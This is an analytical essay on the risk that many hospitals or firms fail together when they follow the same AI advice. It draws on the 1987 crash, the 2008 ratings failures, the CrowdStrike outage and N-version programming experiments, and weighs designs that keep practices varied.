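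Hospitals that choose to adopt AI probably differ from those that don't, so a hospital group or software vendor should introduce it to hospitals in random order. Randomizing whole regions would be better than randomizing single hospitals, because a hospital without the AI might copy a neighbor that has it, which would hide part of the AI's effect.

To measure uptake, researchers would need to know what each manager planned before seeing the advice. They could then calculate

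share of the advice followed = (final stock − planned stock) / (advised stock − planned stock)

If a manager plans to hold 30 days' supply, is advised to hold 5 and settles on 20, the manager has moved 40 percent of the way from the plan to the advice. A simple count of accepted recommendations would treat this as a refusal, and would treat a manager who had planned on 5 days all along as having accepted the advice. Writing down a plan might itself make managers less willing to change it, so the researchers should skip that step at some hospitals and check whether the final stocks differ.

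## Past failures among organizations that shared a practice

A trial of AI advice would probably end before a rare event tested the practices that hospitals had adopted. Records of past disasters are therefore better evidence on the last two of the four conditions, a weakness in the shared practice and an event that exposes it everywhere at once. Two of the best-documented cases come from finance, where many firms use the same methods and investigators can often reconstruct what they did.

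### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Portfolio insurance was a method of limiting losses on shares. Fund managers who used it sold more of their holdings as prices fell, so that a fund would be mostly in cash before it reached the largest loss its owners would accept. They often sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, because these were cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares.

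The economists Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein developed the method and, with John O'Brien, founded a firm in 1981 to sell it. Pension funds liked it because it was meant to protect the gains they had made during a long rise in share prices. By October 1987, it covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady that investigated that month's crash.

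The method was weak because it depended on other people buying. One fund could sell in a falling market at close to the last price, but not if all the funds sold at once. The Brady task force's 1988 report describes what happened when they tried. A large trade deficit, rising interest rates and a proposed tax change that would have discouraged takeovers pushed prices down by about 10 percent between October 14 and 16. After a fall of that size, the method required funds to sell about a fifth of the shares it covered, worth at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion by Friday's close. Some traders guessed that more selling was coming and sold first. On Monday, October 19, portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of shares and futures, roughly 15 percent of all sales in the two markets, and the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. The value of US shares fell by almost $1 trillion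 in four trading days.

All four conditions held, although uptake was high only among the firms' clients. The Dow's 31 percent fall over the four days implies that US shares had been worth about $3.2 trillion, so portfolio insurance covered only 2 to 3 percent of them. That small share may have been enough because everyone traded in the same market, and each sale lowered the price for other investors. A hospital that keeps a small stock of drugs doesn't reduce its neighbor's stock, so many more hospitals would have to follow the same advice before they failed together.

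Economists dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 crash. In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), Richard Roll compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20 percent that month. Portfolio insurance was rare in most of them. It may have made the American fall faster or deeper, but a worldwide crash probably had other causes too. As with the factory closure in the hospital example, the shared practice accounts only for the harm it added to theirs, and nobody knows how large that was.

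### Credit ratings and risk models before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of American mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, so the top layers would lose money only if many borrowers defaulted. Investors relied on three credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to judge how safe each layer was. Moody's alone gave its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, as the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011.

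Credit rating agencies were about as close to a shared adviser as finance had. Investors followed their ratings partly out of trust and partly because rules pushed them to. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many funds' rules allowed them to buy little else.

The safety of a top layer depends on how likely mortgages are to default together. The agencies' models relied on years in which house prices had generally risen, and they underestimated this likelihood. They treated correlated defaults as nearly independent, the same mistake that would make a year with 20 hospital failures seem almost impossible. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12 percent chance that certain triple-A securities, built from layers of other securities, would default within five years, but about 28 percent of them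 defaulted.

House prices fell nationwide by more than a quarter after 2006, exposing the weakness. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. In April 2009, the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks and other financial institutions worldwide would lose about $4.1 trillion on loans and securities, a figure it cut to $3.4 trillion six months later.

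Banks' own risk models had a similar flaw. Many used value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a bank should exceed on, for example, only one trading day in 100. JPMorgan published its method in 1994, and from 1996 international rules let banks use their own models to set capital. The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. UBS told shareholders in a 2008 report that its models had used five years of data from a favorable period, and that its risk managers had relied on triple-A ratings, as other banks apparently had.

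In *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2007), Philippe Jorion examined large US banks' trading results from 1995 to 2003 and found little sign that value-at-risk models were making banks gain and lose money together. The result may well have been correct for those years, but that period didn't include a national collapse in house prices.

All four conditions held before 2008, and there is some evidence that following the same advice made banks' losses worse. In March 2008, supervisors from five countries compared eleven large banks and securities firms. The firms that had avoided the worst losses tended to be more skeptical of credit ratings and had built in-house expertise to assess the securities. These firms may also have been better managed in other ways. Heavy borrowing and dependence on short-term loans spread the losses further, so the trillions lost can't all be attributed to shared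 ratings.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells companies security software that receives frequent automatic updates. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 percent of all Windows devices were affected. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it examined.

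These organizations shared software rather than advice. In terms of the four conditions, the software had a common weakness and the update exposed it everywhere at once. Uptake was automatic for any computer online at the time, without any manager deciding to follow a recommendation.

This difference also affects how an organization recovers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand, and about 99 percent of the affected software was running again ten days later. An AI company could correct its advice about drug stocks as quickly as CrowdStrike withdrew its update, but 100 hospitals with 5 days' supply could not rebuild their stocks while the factory was closed.

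### The surgical safety checklist

Many hospitals share practices without failing together. In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, with steps such as confirming the patient's identity before the operation and counting sponges at the end. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 patients afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent.

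Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, encouraged by these results and by health authorities. From 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly on their use of it. Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of the province's hospitals in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted death rate was 0.71 percent before and 0.65 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

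The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. The checklist may have helped there, but a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, is very unlikely. Ontario's patients faced a lower risk to begin with, and some of the original hospitals were in much poorer countries. Surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. In South Carolina, deaths fell in hospitals that completed a voluntary program to introduce the checklist carefully, but not in the state's other hospitals. The hospitals that completed the program may have been more motivated, however.

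Ontario's hospitals received similar advice, and uptake was high, at least on paper. No serious weakness appeared in the checklist, and it is hard to think of an event that would make it fail in every hospital on the same day. A missed step in one operating room harms one patient, and other hospitals can still treat theirs. Many shared practices, including ones that an AI would recommend, are probably also unlikely to fail everywhere at once.

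The checklist shows how a shared practice can disappoint everywhere without causing a disaster. Hospitals that adopted it because of the 2009 study were learning from evidence, but that evidence came from eight hospitals unlike many of the adopters. Nearly every hospital in Ontario adopted the checklist, so Urbach and colleagues could only compare operations before and after adoption in the same hospitals.

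### Why disaster records mislead

The cases from 1987 and 2008 show that a shared practice can cause widespread harm, but not how often it does. A search that starts with disasters will miss the shared practices that worked, because those don't produce disaster reports.

Suppose hospitals share 500 practices, and five of those practices, or 1 percent, eventually cause a joint failure. A researcher who reads only the reports on those failures will find a shared practice behind every one and could easily conclude that sharing is dangerous. To judge whether it is, the researcher needs to know both the 1 percent rate and how much harm came from practices that varied between hospitals.

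Harms are harder to find when they are scattered over time. If 100 hospitals each run out of a drug once over 20 years, in different months, there may be no inquiry, whereas there will be several if all 100 run out in the same week.

The records can also make shared practices look too safe. A researcher looking back on 20 years without a factory closure would probably class the 5-day stock rule as a success. A fairer test would list practices before anyone knew the results, record how many organizations used each one, and then count both joint and separate failures. It would still need to cover a long period or many kinds of practice to include enough rare events.

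### How financial authorities judge the risk from AI

The losses in 1987, 2008 and 2024 were observed, whereas the harm that financial authorities describe from AI advice is mostly anticipated. Their reasons for expecting it draw heavily on the older cases.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the European Union body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. One of their concerns is model uniformity, meaning that many institutions use similar AI models. A flaw in a shared model, or a corrupt update to its data, could make them all fail at once. Regulators' usual stress tests might miss this risk because they track what banks owe one another, and banks can use the same model without owing one another anything.

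Cecchetti and colleagues list five sources of systemic risk, such as heavy borrowing and many institutions' exposure to the same loss, and judge that model uniformity contributes to four of them. For example, firms with similar models may react to bad news in the same way, which does more damage if they have borrowed heavily. They make clear that this count doesn't measure how large or likely the harm is. They also point out that uniformity is older than AI. Finance students learn from the same textbooks, risk managers all try to follow best practice, and the four largest suppliers of financial risk management systems have more than half the market.

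They see a related danger in AI's dependence on past data, which contain few extreme events. If many institutions have the same overoptimistic estimate of a rare loss, they may all take too much risk. A crisis could then begin before the loss occurs, when people learn that the estimate was wrong and rush to sell.

Trust could strengthen both effects. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who knew that advice came from an AI relied on it too much, even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. Other research they cite found that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A shared adviser might therefore have many users for years and then lose most of them in a week, and they would all need a replacement at the same time.

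The harm they can point to so far has other causes. They use the CrowdStrike outage to illustrate dependence on a supplier that is hard to replace. They also discuss flash crashes, sudden price falls that high-speed trading can set off, but note that prices have recovered quickly and few institutions have suffered. They broadly conclude that regulators can manage AI's risks mainly by adjusting existing tools, such as rules on how much capital banks hold and circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast and which US exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash. These tools could limit the damage when many firms sell together, but would not make the AI systems' advice more varied. European financial authorities also have no direct power over most AI providers, which are neither financial institutions nor based in the European Union.

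### Indicators of shared dependence

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has looked at how those authorities could detect the problem. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, draws partly on a survey with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most respondents collected information on how financial firms used AI, but few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together. Fewer than half gathered data every year and none did so more often, though AI companies can replace their models several times a year.

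The FSB proposes a range of indicators. Some measure how far firms depend on a few suppliers (concentration) and how easily they could switch to another (substitutability). Others are indirect signs that firms may make similar decisions. The table adapts some of the FSB's indicators to hospitals.

| Indicator for financial firms | What it could show | Equivalent for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers | Dependence on outside suppliers | Share of stock-control tools that come from vendors |
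| Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones | Concentration | Number of drug-ordering services that depend on one AI company |
| Cost and performance of widely used AI services | Substitutability | Whether another AI could do the same job at a similar price |
| Number of firms using each common model or source of training data | Possible similarity of decisions | Number of hospitals whose tools use each model |
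| How independently AI acts in important markets | Chance for people to intervene | Share of orders that AI places without a manager's approval |

These indicators could reveal links that a list of suppliers would not show, such as several vendors building their products on one model. To find these links, authorities would need consistent answers from the organizations they survey. But the FSB reports that when financial firms modify an outside supplier's model, some call it a third-party model and others call it their own.

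The indicators are less useful for judging whether switching to another AI would make advice more varied. A hospital with three alternatives as cheap and accurate as its current AI may look well protected, but all three might recommend 5 days' supply, since tests of language models have found that accurate models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The indicators also don't show whether the advised practice has a weakness. To find a weakness, someone would have to examine the stock rule itself and ask what would happen in a long factory closure.

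The FSB says there is still little empirical evidence that AI has affected market outcomes by making firms' decisions more alike. It has no direct measure of this, such as stress test results. One study it cites, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, found that trading volume and price movements changed when ChatGPT was unavailable. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect trading, but it doesn't show that they make the same trades. The FSB also reports that financial firms appeared to be making limited use of generative AI in their critical operations in 2025. A shared mistake would do the most damage in those operations, so the lack of observed harm is only mildly reassuring.

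### An insurer's view

Correlated failure matters to insurers because they can pay for one customer's loss out of many customers' premiums, but not if most customers claim at once. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report by University of St. Gallen researchers and Zurich Insurance Group, warns that AI systems that seem independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across businesses and whole industries (announced in the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience*, 2026).

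Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the two routes to shared failure that the researchers identify. "Concentration" is reliance on the same provider, model or infrastructure, where one breakdown can affect many organizations. "Correlation" means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or ways of reaching decisions. The researchers mention the CrowdStrike outage, an example of concentration, but note that it was not directly related to AI. The hospitals' 5-day rule could spread by either route. If it spread by correlation, every AI system would appear to be working normally, and the first sign of trouble might be a pattern of complaints or insurance claims from organizations with no obvious connection.

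The researchers sort AI risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Ordinary insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. Insurance for losses at the other extreme, whose causes and size nobody can estimate well in advance, might need government support, which some terrorism and natural disaster insurance already has. A risk can move from one zone to another as more organizations adopt AI or as their safeguards improve.

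The evidence behind the zones is expert opinion. Between July and September 2026, the researchers interviewed 50 people, including 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. Zurich's staff know a great deal about insurance claims, but their employer sells protection against such risks. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the zones are only conceptual and give no probabilities of failure. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) adds that the research did not measure how often widespread AI failures happen or what they cost.

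The researchers recommend that organizations trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can overrule an AI's decisions, switch to an alternative or keep essential work going without it. A hospital could, for example, ask its pharmacy staff to plan for a 20-day interruption in supply without consulting the AI. The staff might find that 5 days' supply is too little, even if every AI system on the market recommends it.

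Changes in insurance could also give an early warning, and the researchers suggest watching for higher premiums, lower payout limits, new exclusions and demands for more documentation. The signs in 2026 were mild. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI, rather than adding exclusions. But this is weak evidence of safety, because cyber policies may not cover losses from bad advice, and insurers have few past claims to estimate the cost of a mistake that many organizations make together.

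## Ways of giving advice that keep practices varied

Authorities and insurers may be able to detect that many organizations depend on one AI, but detecting this doesn't make the organizations' practices more varied. A shared adviser could do that by recommending different practices to different organizations, or the organizations could consult different advisers. Either way, some organizations will probably get a practice that looks slightly worse than the best one available, so the benefit of variety has to outweigh that disadvantage.

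### Two practices and 100 hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals can each use practice A or practice B. Each year, A has a 5 percent chance of failing at once in every hospital that uses it, and B has an independent 6 percent chance of doing the same. If all the hospitals use A, an average of five fail per year, and there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 fail. If 50 use each practice, the average rises to 5.5, but all 100 fail only if both practices fail in the same year, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3 percent.

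If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the hospitals should all use A. If harm grows as the square, the expected loss with everyone on A is 0.05 × 100² = 500. With an even split, A alone fails in 4.7 percent of years, B alone in 5.7 percent and both in 0.3 percent, so the expected loss is

0.047 × 50² + 0.057 × 50² + 0.003 × 100² = 290

The split is still better if harm grows more slowly than the square of the number of failures, as long as ten times as many failures do more than about 14 times as much harm.

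The gain shrinks if a shared cause can make both practices fail. The table adds such a cause but keeps each practice's total risk at 5 or 6 percent.

| Yearly chance of a cause shared by A and B | Chance that all 100 fail under an even split | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 290 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 335 |
| 2% | 2.1% | 381 |
| 4% | 4.0% | 476 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 525 |

In the last row, B fails whenever A does and sometimes even when A doesn't, so the split is worse than having everyone use A. Two practices that look different can easily be related in this way. For example, two suppliers might buy the same ingredient from one factory.

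Six designs could produce such a split or otherwise reduce the risk. None can stop a factory from closing, but each weakens at least one of the other three conditions for correlated failure.

| Design | Condition it mainly weakens | Information it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among near-equal practices | Similar advice | How close the practices are |
| Tailoring to local facts | Similar advice | Each organization's circumstances |
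| A limit on each practice's share | Similar advice | Which organizations use which practice |
| Staggered adoption | A weakness in the practice | Results from early adopters |
| Telling users how common the advice is | High uptake | How many others received it, and the evidence for it |
| Several vendors or models | Similar advice | Whether their errors differ |

### Random choice among near-equal practices

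In this design, the adviser estimates how well each practice would work, keeps those within a set margin of the best, and picks one of them at random for each hospital. Ordinary software should make the random choice, because language models are poor at deliberately varying their answers. The software should also store the result, so that a manager can't keep asking until they get the answer they want. If 100 hospitals were each assigned one of two practices with equal probability, there would be about a 96 percent chance that each practice went to between 40 and 60 hospitals.

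The nearest evidence concerns people competing for scarce goods. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that algorithms should often use lotteries to allocate things like job interviews. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that someone with only a slightly weaker claim to a good than another person should still have some chance of getting it.

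One recommendation is to randomize only near the cutoff. For example, if 200 people apply for 50 interviews, the strongest 25 get one automatically, and a weighted lottery among the next 50 fills the other 25. In one set of simulations, this kind of lottery lowered the expected quality of the people selected by about 2 percent. When more than two employers used it, the share of applicants rejected by every employer fell by over 20 percent.

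In another test, Jain and colleagues used disagreement between models to choose who entered the lottery. They used Swiss records to train 11 versions of a model to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year and so most needed help. People selected by all the versions got a place, and those selected by only some entered a lottery. With one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places, yet the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 percent.

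The fairness argument for lotteries doesn't apply to hospital practices, because every hospital can use practice A without one. The argument is also disputed. Hedden and Raghavan point out that Broome simply finds it plausible that weaker claims deserve a chance, and they suggest that fairness may only require giving goods to the people with the strongest claims. Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery would be very unfair if someone with a trivial need beat someone whose life was at stake. This is one reason Jain and colleagues exclude very strong and very weak claims from the lottery. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant separately.

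Hospitals could use disagreement among versions of an AI adviser to decide when to choose at random. If 11 versions split six to five between two rules for stocking supplies, choosing at random probably does little harm. If all 11 agree, there may be no good reason to do so.

Choosing at random among practices that are about equally good doesn't prevent correlated failure if the practices share a weakness. If an AI randomly advises hospitals to keep 5, 6 or 7 days' supply, a 20-day factory closure would still leave all of them short. Random choice can also give a hospital a practice that clashes with its other choices. This is why, in the simulations of research teams, random advice helped only on separable problems, where the value of one choice doesn't depend on the others.

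### Tailoring to local facts

A tailored adviser asks each hospital how often deliveries arrive, how far away the depot is and how much the hospital can store, then recommends the practice that fits best. Managers would probably accept this design most easily, because nobody gets a practice that looks worse for their own hospital. It also removes weaknesses that come from a poor fit, such as a 5-day stock on an island. In the simulations, tailored advice worked on a wider range of problems than random advice, but Fazelpour and colleagues note that it depends on organizations documenting facts that staff often know but never write down.

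Tailored advice can look varied without making failures more independent. Suppose an adviser tells every hospital to hold enough stock to cover three times the usual gap between deliveries. Hospitals with deliveries every one to five days would hold between 3 and 15 days' supply, and all of them would run out if the factory that supplies them closed for 20 days. The amounts differ, but they come from one rule that doesn't account for a factory closure. Tailoring may also change the advice only slightly, as it did when researchers told ChatGPT about an organization's circumstances before asking for strategic advice.

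### A limit on each practice's share

An adviser could record which practice each hospital uses and stop recommending a practice once it reaches a set share of hospitals. This controls the numbers more precisely than a lottery, and a fairly loose limit can provide much of the benefit of an even split. In the two-practice example, capping A at 80 hospitals cuts the expected squared loss from 500 to 354, about 70 percent of the reduction an even split would achieve, and raises the average number of failures only from 5 to 5.2. The best division is about 55 hospitals on A and 45 on B, but its expected squared loss of 288 is only slightly lower than the even split's.

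The main difficulty is that an adviser has information only about its own users. If a rival recommends A to everyone else, the limit does little to keep practices varied. The register may also record only what the adviser recommended, not what hospitals did, and a hospital assigned to B might copy a neighbor that uses A without reporting it. A regulator could combine several advisers' records, using indicators like those the Financial Stability Board proposes, but only if vendors and hospitals reported what they used.

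Someone also has to decide which hospitals get B. If the limit works on a first-come basis, the hospitals that ask last get the practice that looks worse, and these may be the small ones. Giving B to the hospitals it would burden least, such as those with spare storage, would make more sense. The limit should also apply within each region, so that if one hospital's practice fails, a nearby hospital has one that still works.

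### Staggered adoption with outcome reporting

The adviser can recommend a new practice to a few hospitals, collect their results, and then extend or withdraw the recommendation. This gives people a chance to find a weakness while few hospitals are exposed to it.

*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) explains how the schedule for trying two practices affects the total loss compared with using the better one from the start. The simplest schedule is to try each practice a fixed number of times and then use whichever did better. An adaptive schedule is to mix the two until the evidence clearly favors one, so the trial can end early if the other is much worse. Over *T* decisions, the worst-case loss grows roughly as *T*^(2/3) under the simple schedule and as √*T* under the adaptive one. For 10,000 decisions, these are about 460 and 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

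These results assume that every trial provides fresh evidence. When failures have a common cause, each year provides only one observation of A, however many hospitals use it. Researchers would need about 8,000 years of records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between risks of 5 and 6 percent at the usual significance level. An adviser's claim that A is safer than B would therefore have to rest on reasoning about what could go wrong.

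Hospitals could learn faster by reporting near misses. If each hospital reported the fewest days' supply it had on hand each month, the reports would reveal dangerously low stocks long before anyone ran out. A planning exercise for a long supply interruption could reveal the problem sooner.

Even a well-run trial only delays uniformity if every hospital adopts the new practice when the trial succeeds. To keep practices varied, some hospitals would have to continue the old practice after the trial ended.

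### Telling users how common the advice is

An adviser could state with every recommendation how many other organizations have received it and what evidence supports it. A pharmacy manager might learn that 83 of 100 hospitals got the same advice, and that it rests on two studies, neither of which covered a long interruption. Some managers would then decline the advice, which would weaken the second condition, high uptake.

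Telling managers how many hospitals use each practice could, in favorable circumstances, replace a formal limit. Suppose again that each failed hospital's loss is proportional to the number that fail at the same time. Managers who knew the counts would have a reason to switch until neither A nor B was more attractive. That happens with about 55 hospitals on A, the same division that minimizes the total loss. But if patients or the government bear the extra harm, a manager will simply compare 5 percent with 6 percent and choose A.

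Disclosing information can also make people's choices more alike. In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) describe a case in which an Israeli court ordered the government to reveal how well public hospitals performed liver transplants on children. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations virtually stopped in Israel. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) notes that showing users all earlier reviews can lead them to herd on an inferior option.

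A manager could also read "83 of 100 hospitals" as a recommendation, so the adviser should report the number of users separately from the number of independent studies and explain why a large number of users can be a risk. Even then, managers who read the same warning might all switch to B. Researchers do not appear to have tested such labels on organizations.

### Several vendors or models

Organizations could also use several advisers instead of one. Engineers tested a similar idea in software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a vote among three is much more reliable than any one of them.

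*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple missile-defense system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

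The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests on average, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

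Knight and Leveson suggested that different people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They didn't think the written requirements caused the shared mistakes, because they had corrected the requirements after an earlier experiment. They warned against relying on chance to produce diversity, and pointed out that hardware designers look for ways in which several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it.

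In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Changing the coding system often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller if the points form a long, thin triangle.

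Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that drop came from one program that failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. A vote can overrule one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. The 5,452 groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed because of the same mistake. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests failed afterward, so relying on Codex alone would have beaten voting, although nobody could have known this in advance.

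It can also be hard to show that different systems are independent enough. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 tests, they fail together once in 10 billion, so testers would need far more than 10 billion tests to check. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when failures have to be extremely rare.

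Hospitals can use several models in two ways: each hospital can follow one of them, or every hospital can follow their majority vote. Suppose there are three models, each with an independent 5 percent chance of recommending a stock rule that fails. If a third of the hospitals follow each model, the expected squared loss is about 183, compared with 500 if all follow one. If every hospital follows the majority, all 100 do the same thing, but the majority is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time, so the expected loss falls to about 73. In this case, improving the shared answer reduces the loss more than variety does. Both approaches help less when the models share errors. If four of the five percentage points come from a mistake common to all three models, the expected losses are 434 with different models and 403 with voting. This second case is more realistic because errors are correlated between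 real vendors' models.

Developers with only one dataset might try to create independent models by training each on a separate part of it, a method that Cohen and colleagues analyze. Splitting the data doesn't help with cases that are missing from the whole dataset, and it makes each model more likely to have seen no examples of a rare case.

### Who would accept the second practice

An even split gives half the hospitals the practice that looks worse. Drivers are sometimes treated similarly, often without knowing it. Kremer and colleagues report that the navigation app Waze sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about traffic there. The company has to limit how often it "sacrifices" drivers, or they may stop using the app. A slow road delays a driver by a few minutes, but a shortage of an essential drug could kill patients, who have no say in the hospital's choice.

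Doctors who compare treatments in a trial normally need patients' consent and real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A hospital could reasonably ask the same of an AI adviser. If the estimated risks of two practices are 5 and 6 percent and nobody could confirm the difference from records, the uncertainty is real. The adviser's provider would still have to tell managers that the adviser assigns practices partly for the benefit of other hospitals.

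Liability also gives managers a reason to prefer A. Courts in many countries judge professionals partly by what competent colleagues do. If A fails everywhere, each manager can point out that 99 others made the same choice. If only B fails, its users must explain choosing the practice with the higher estimated risk, and a record of the adviser ranking A first could be used against them. A professional body could reduce this pressure by listing both practices as acceptable before anything goes wrong. Hospitals that benefit from the variety could also pay those that use B.

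### Persuading organizations to explore

Economists have studied how an adviser could get people to try an uncertain option without paying or forcing them. To do this, the adviser must have results from many users and reveal only some of them.

Suppose A is worth 0, 6 or 12 to every hospital and B is worth 0 or 10, and each option's possible values are equally likely. A is worth 6 on average and B only 5, so the first hospital uses A. If A proves to be worth 6 and everyone sees this result, nobody ever tries B, even though it has an even chance of being worth 10.

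The adviser can instead keep the first result private and recommend B to the second hospital whenever A was worth 0 or 6. The second hospital knows this rule. When it receives the recommendation, it works out that A is worth 3 on average and B 5, so it tries B. The adviser then has results for both practices and can recommend the better one to everyone else. If A was worth 6, the second hospital gives up one point on average for the benefit of the rest.

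Kremer and colleagues prove that in this kind of setting, where one trial reveals exactly what a practice is worth, the number of people who get the inferior option has a fixed limit, no matter how many people come later. They also show when persuasion is impossible. For example, if A were always worth at least 6, the second hospital would never have a reason to try B. They argue that if the adviser's provider had money to spend on incentives, all of it should go to the second user.

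*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) considers an adviser that recommends an unproven product to a random fraction of users. Suppose a new practice has a 40 percent chance of being good, and hospitals will try it only if they think that chance is at least 50 percent. If the practice is good, the adviser's own research has a one-in-eight chance of confirming it; if it is bad, the research never confirms it. The adviser recommends a confirmed practice to every hospital. If it also recommends unconfirmed practices to 20 percent of hospitals, exactly half of all its recommendations are for good practices. If it recommended them to more than 20 percent, hospitals would stop following its recommendations.

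In Che and Hörner's full model, the adviser at first recommends the product to a small fraction of people, because few have tried it and a recommendation isn't yet credible. The fraction grows as confirmation becomes more plausible, and the adviser stops recommending the product if no good news arrives for long enough. This resembles staggered adoption and has the same difficulty with rare events.

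An adviser that withholds results could be accused of dishonesty. In these models, withholding a result doesn't have to involve a lie, because users know the rule and follow it because they expect to benefit. Real pharmacy managers would probably not know the rule. If a manager asked whether the evidence favored B, the adviser would have to give a false answer, refuse to answer, or give a true answer that ended the experiment. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, acknowledges that such systems can put more strain on some individuals while benefiting the group as a whole.

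Secrecy may not work well either, because hospitals can tell one another their results or wait for others to go first. *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, Microsoft's abstract of a talk by Hörner, says that full transparency may be best if people can choose when to receive a recommendation. A more open method shows each hospital real results from only some earlier users and lets it decide. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* proposes partial disclosure to keep some streams of information independent, partly because people may dislike bare recommendations or being singled out to explore.

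None of these methods can sustain an even split indefinitely. If the adviser always assigns A and B by coin toss, its recommendation contains no information about which is better. A hospital that understood this would use whichever practice it already preferred, unless it had another reason to follow the recommendation, such as payment, a legal requirement or its own interest in not failing at the same time as its neighbors.

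### The case for uniformity

When one treatment is known to be best, varying treatment can cause avoidable deaths. Suppose 10,000 patients need treatment, and 4 percent die with the better treatment and 8 percent with the worse one. Giving half of them the worse treatment would cause 200 extra deaths on average. If the better treatment has no weakness that could harm many patients at once, using both treatments does not protect against correlated failure.

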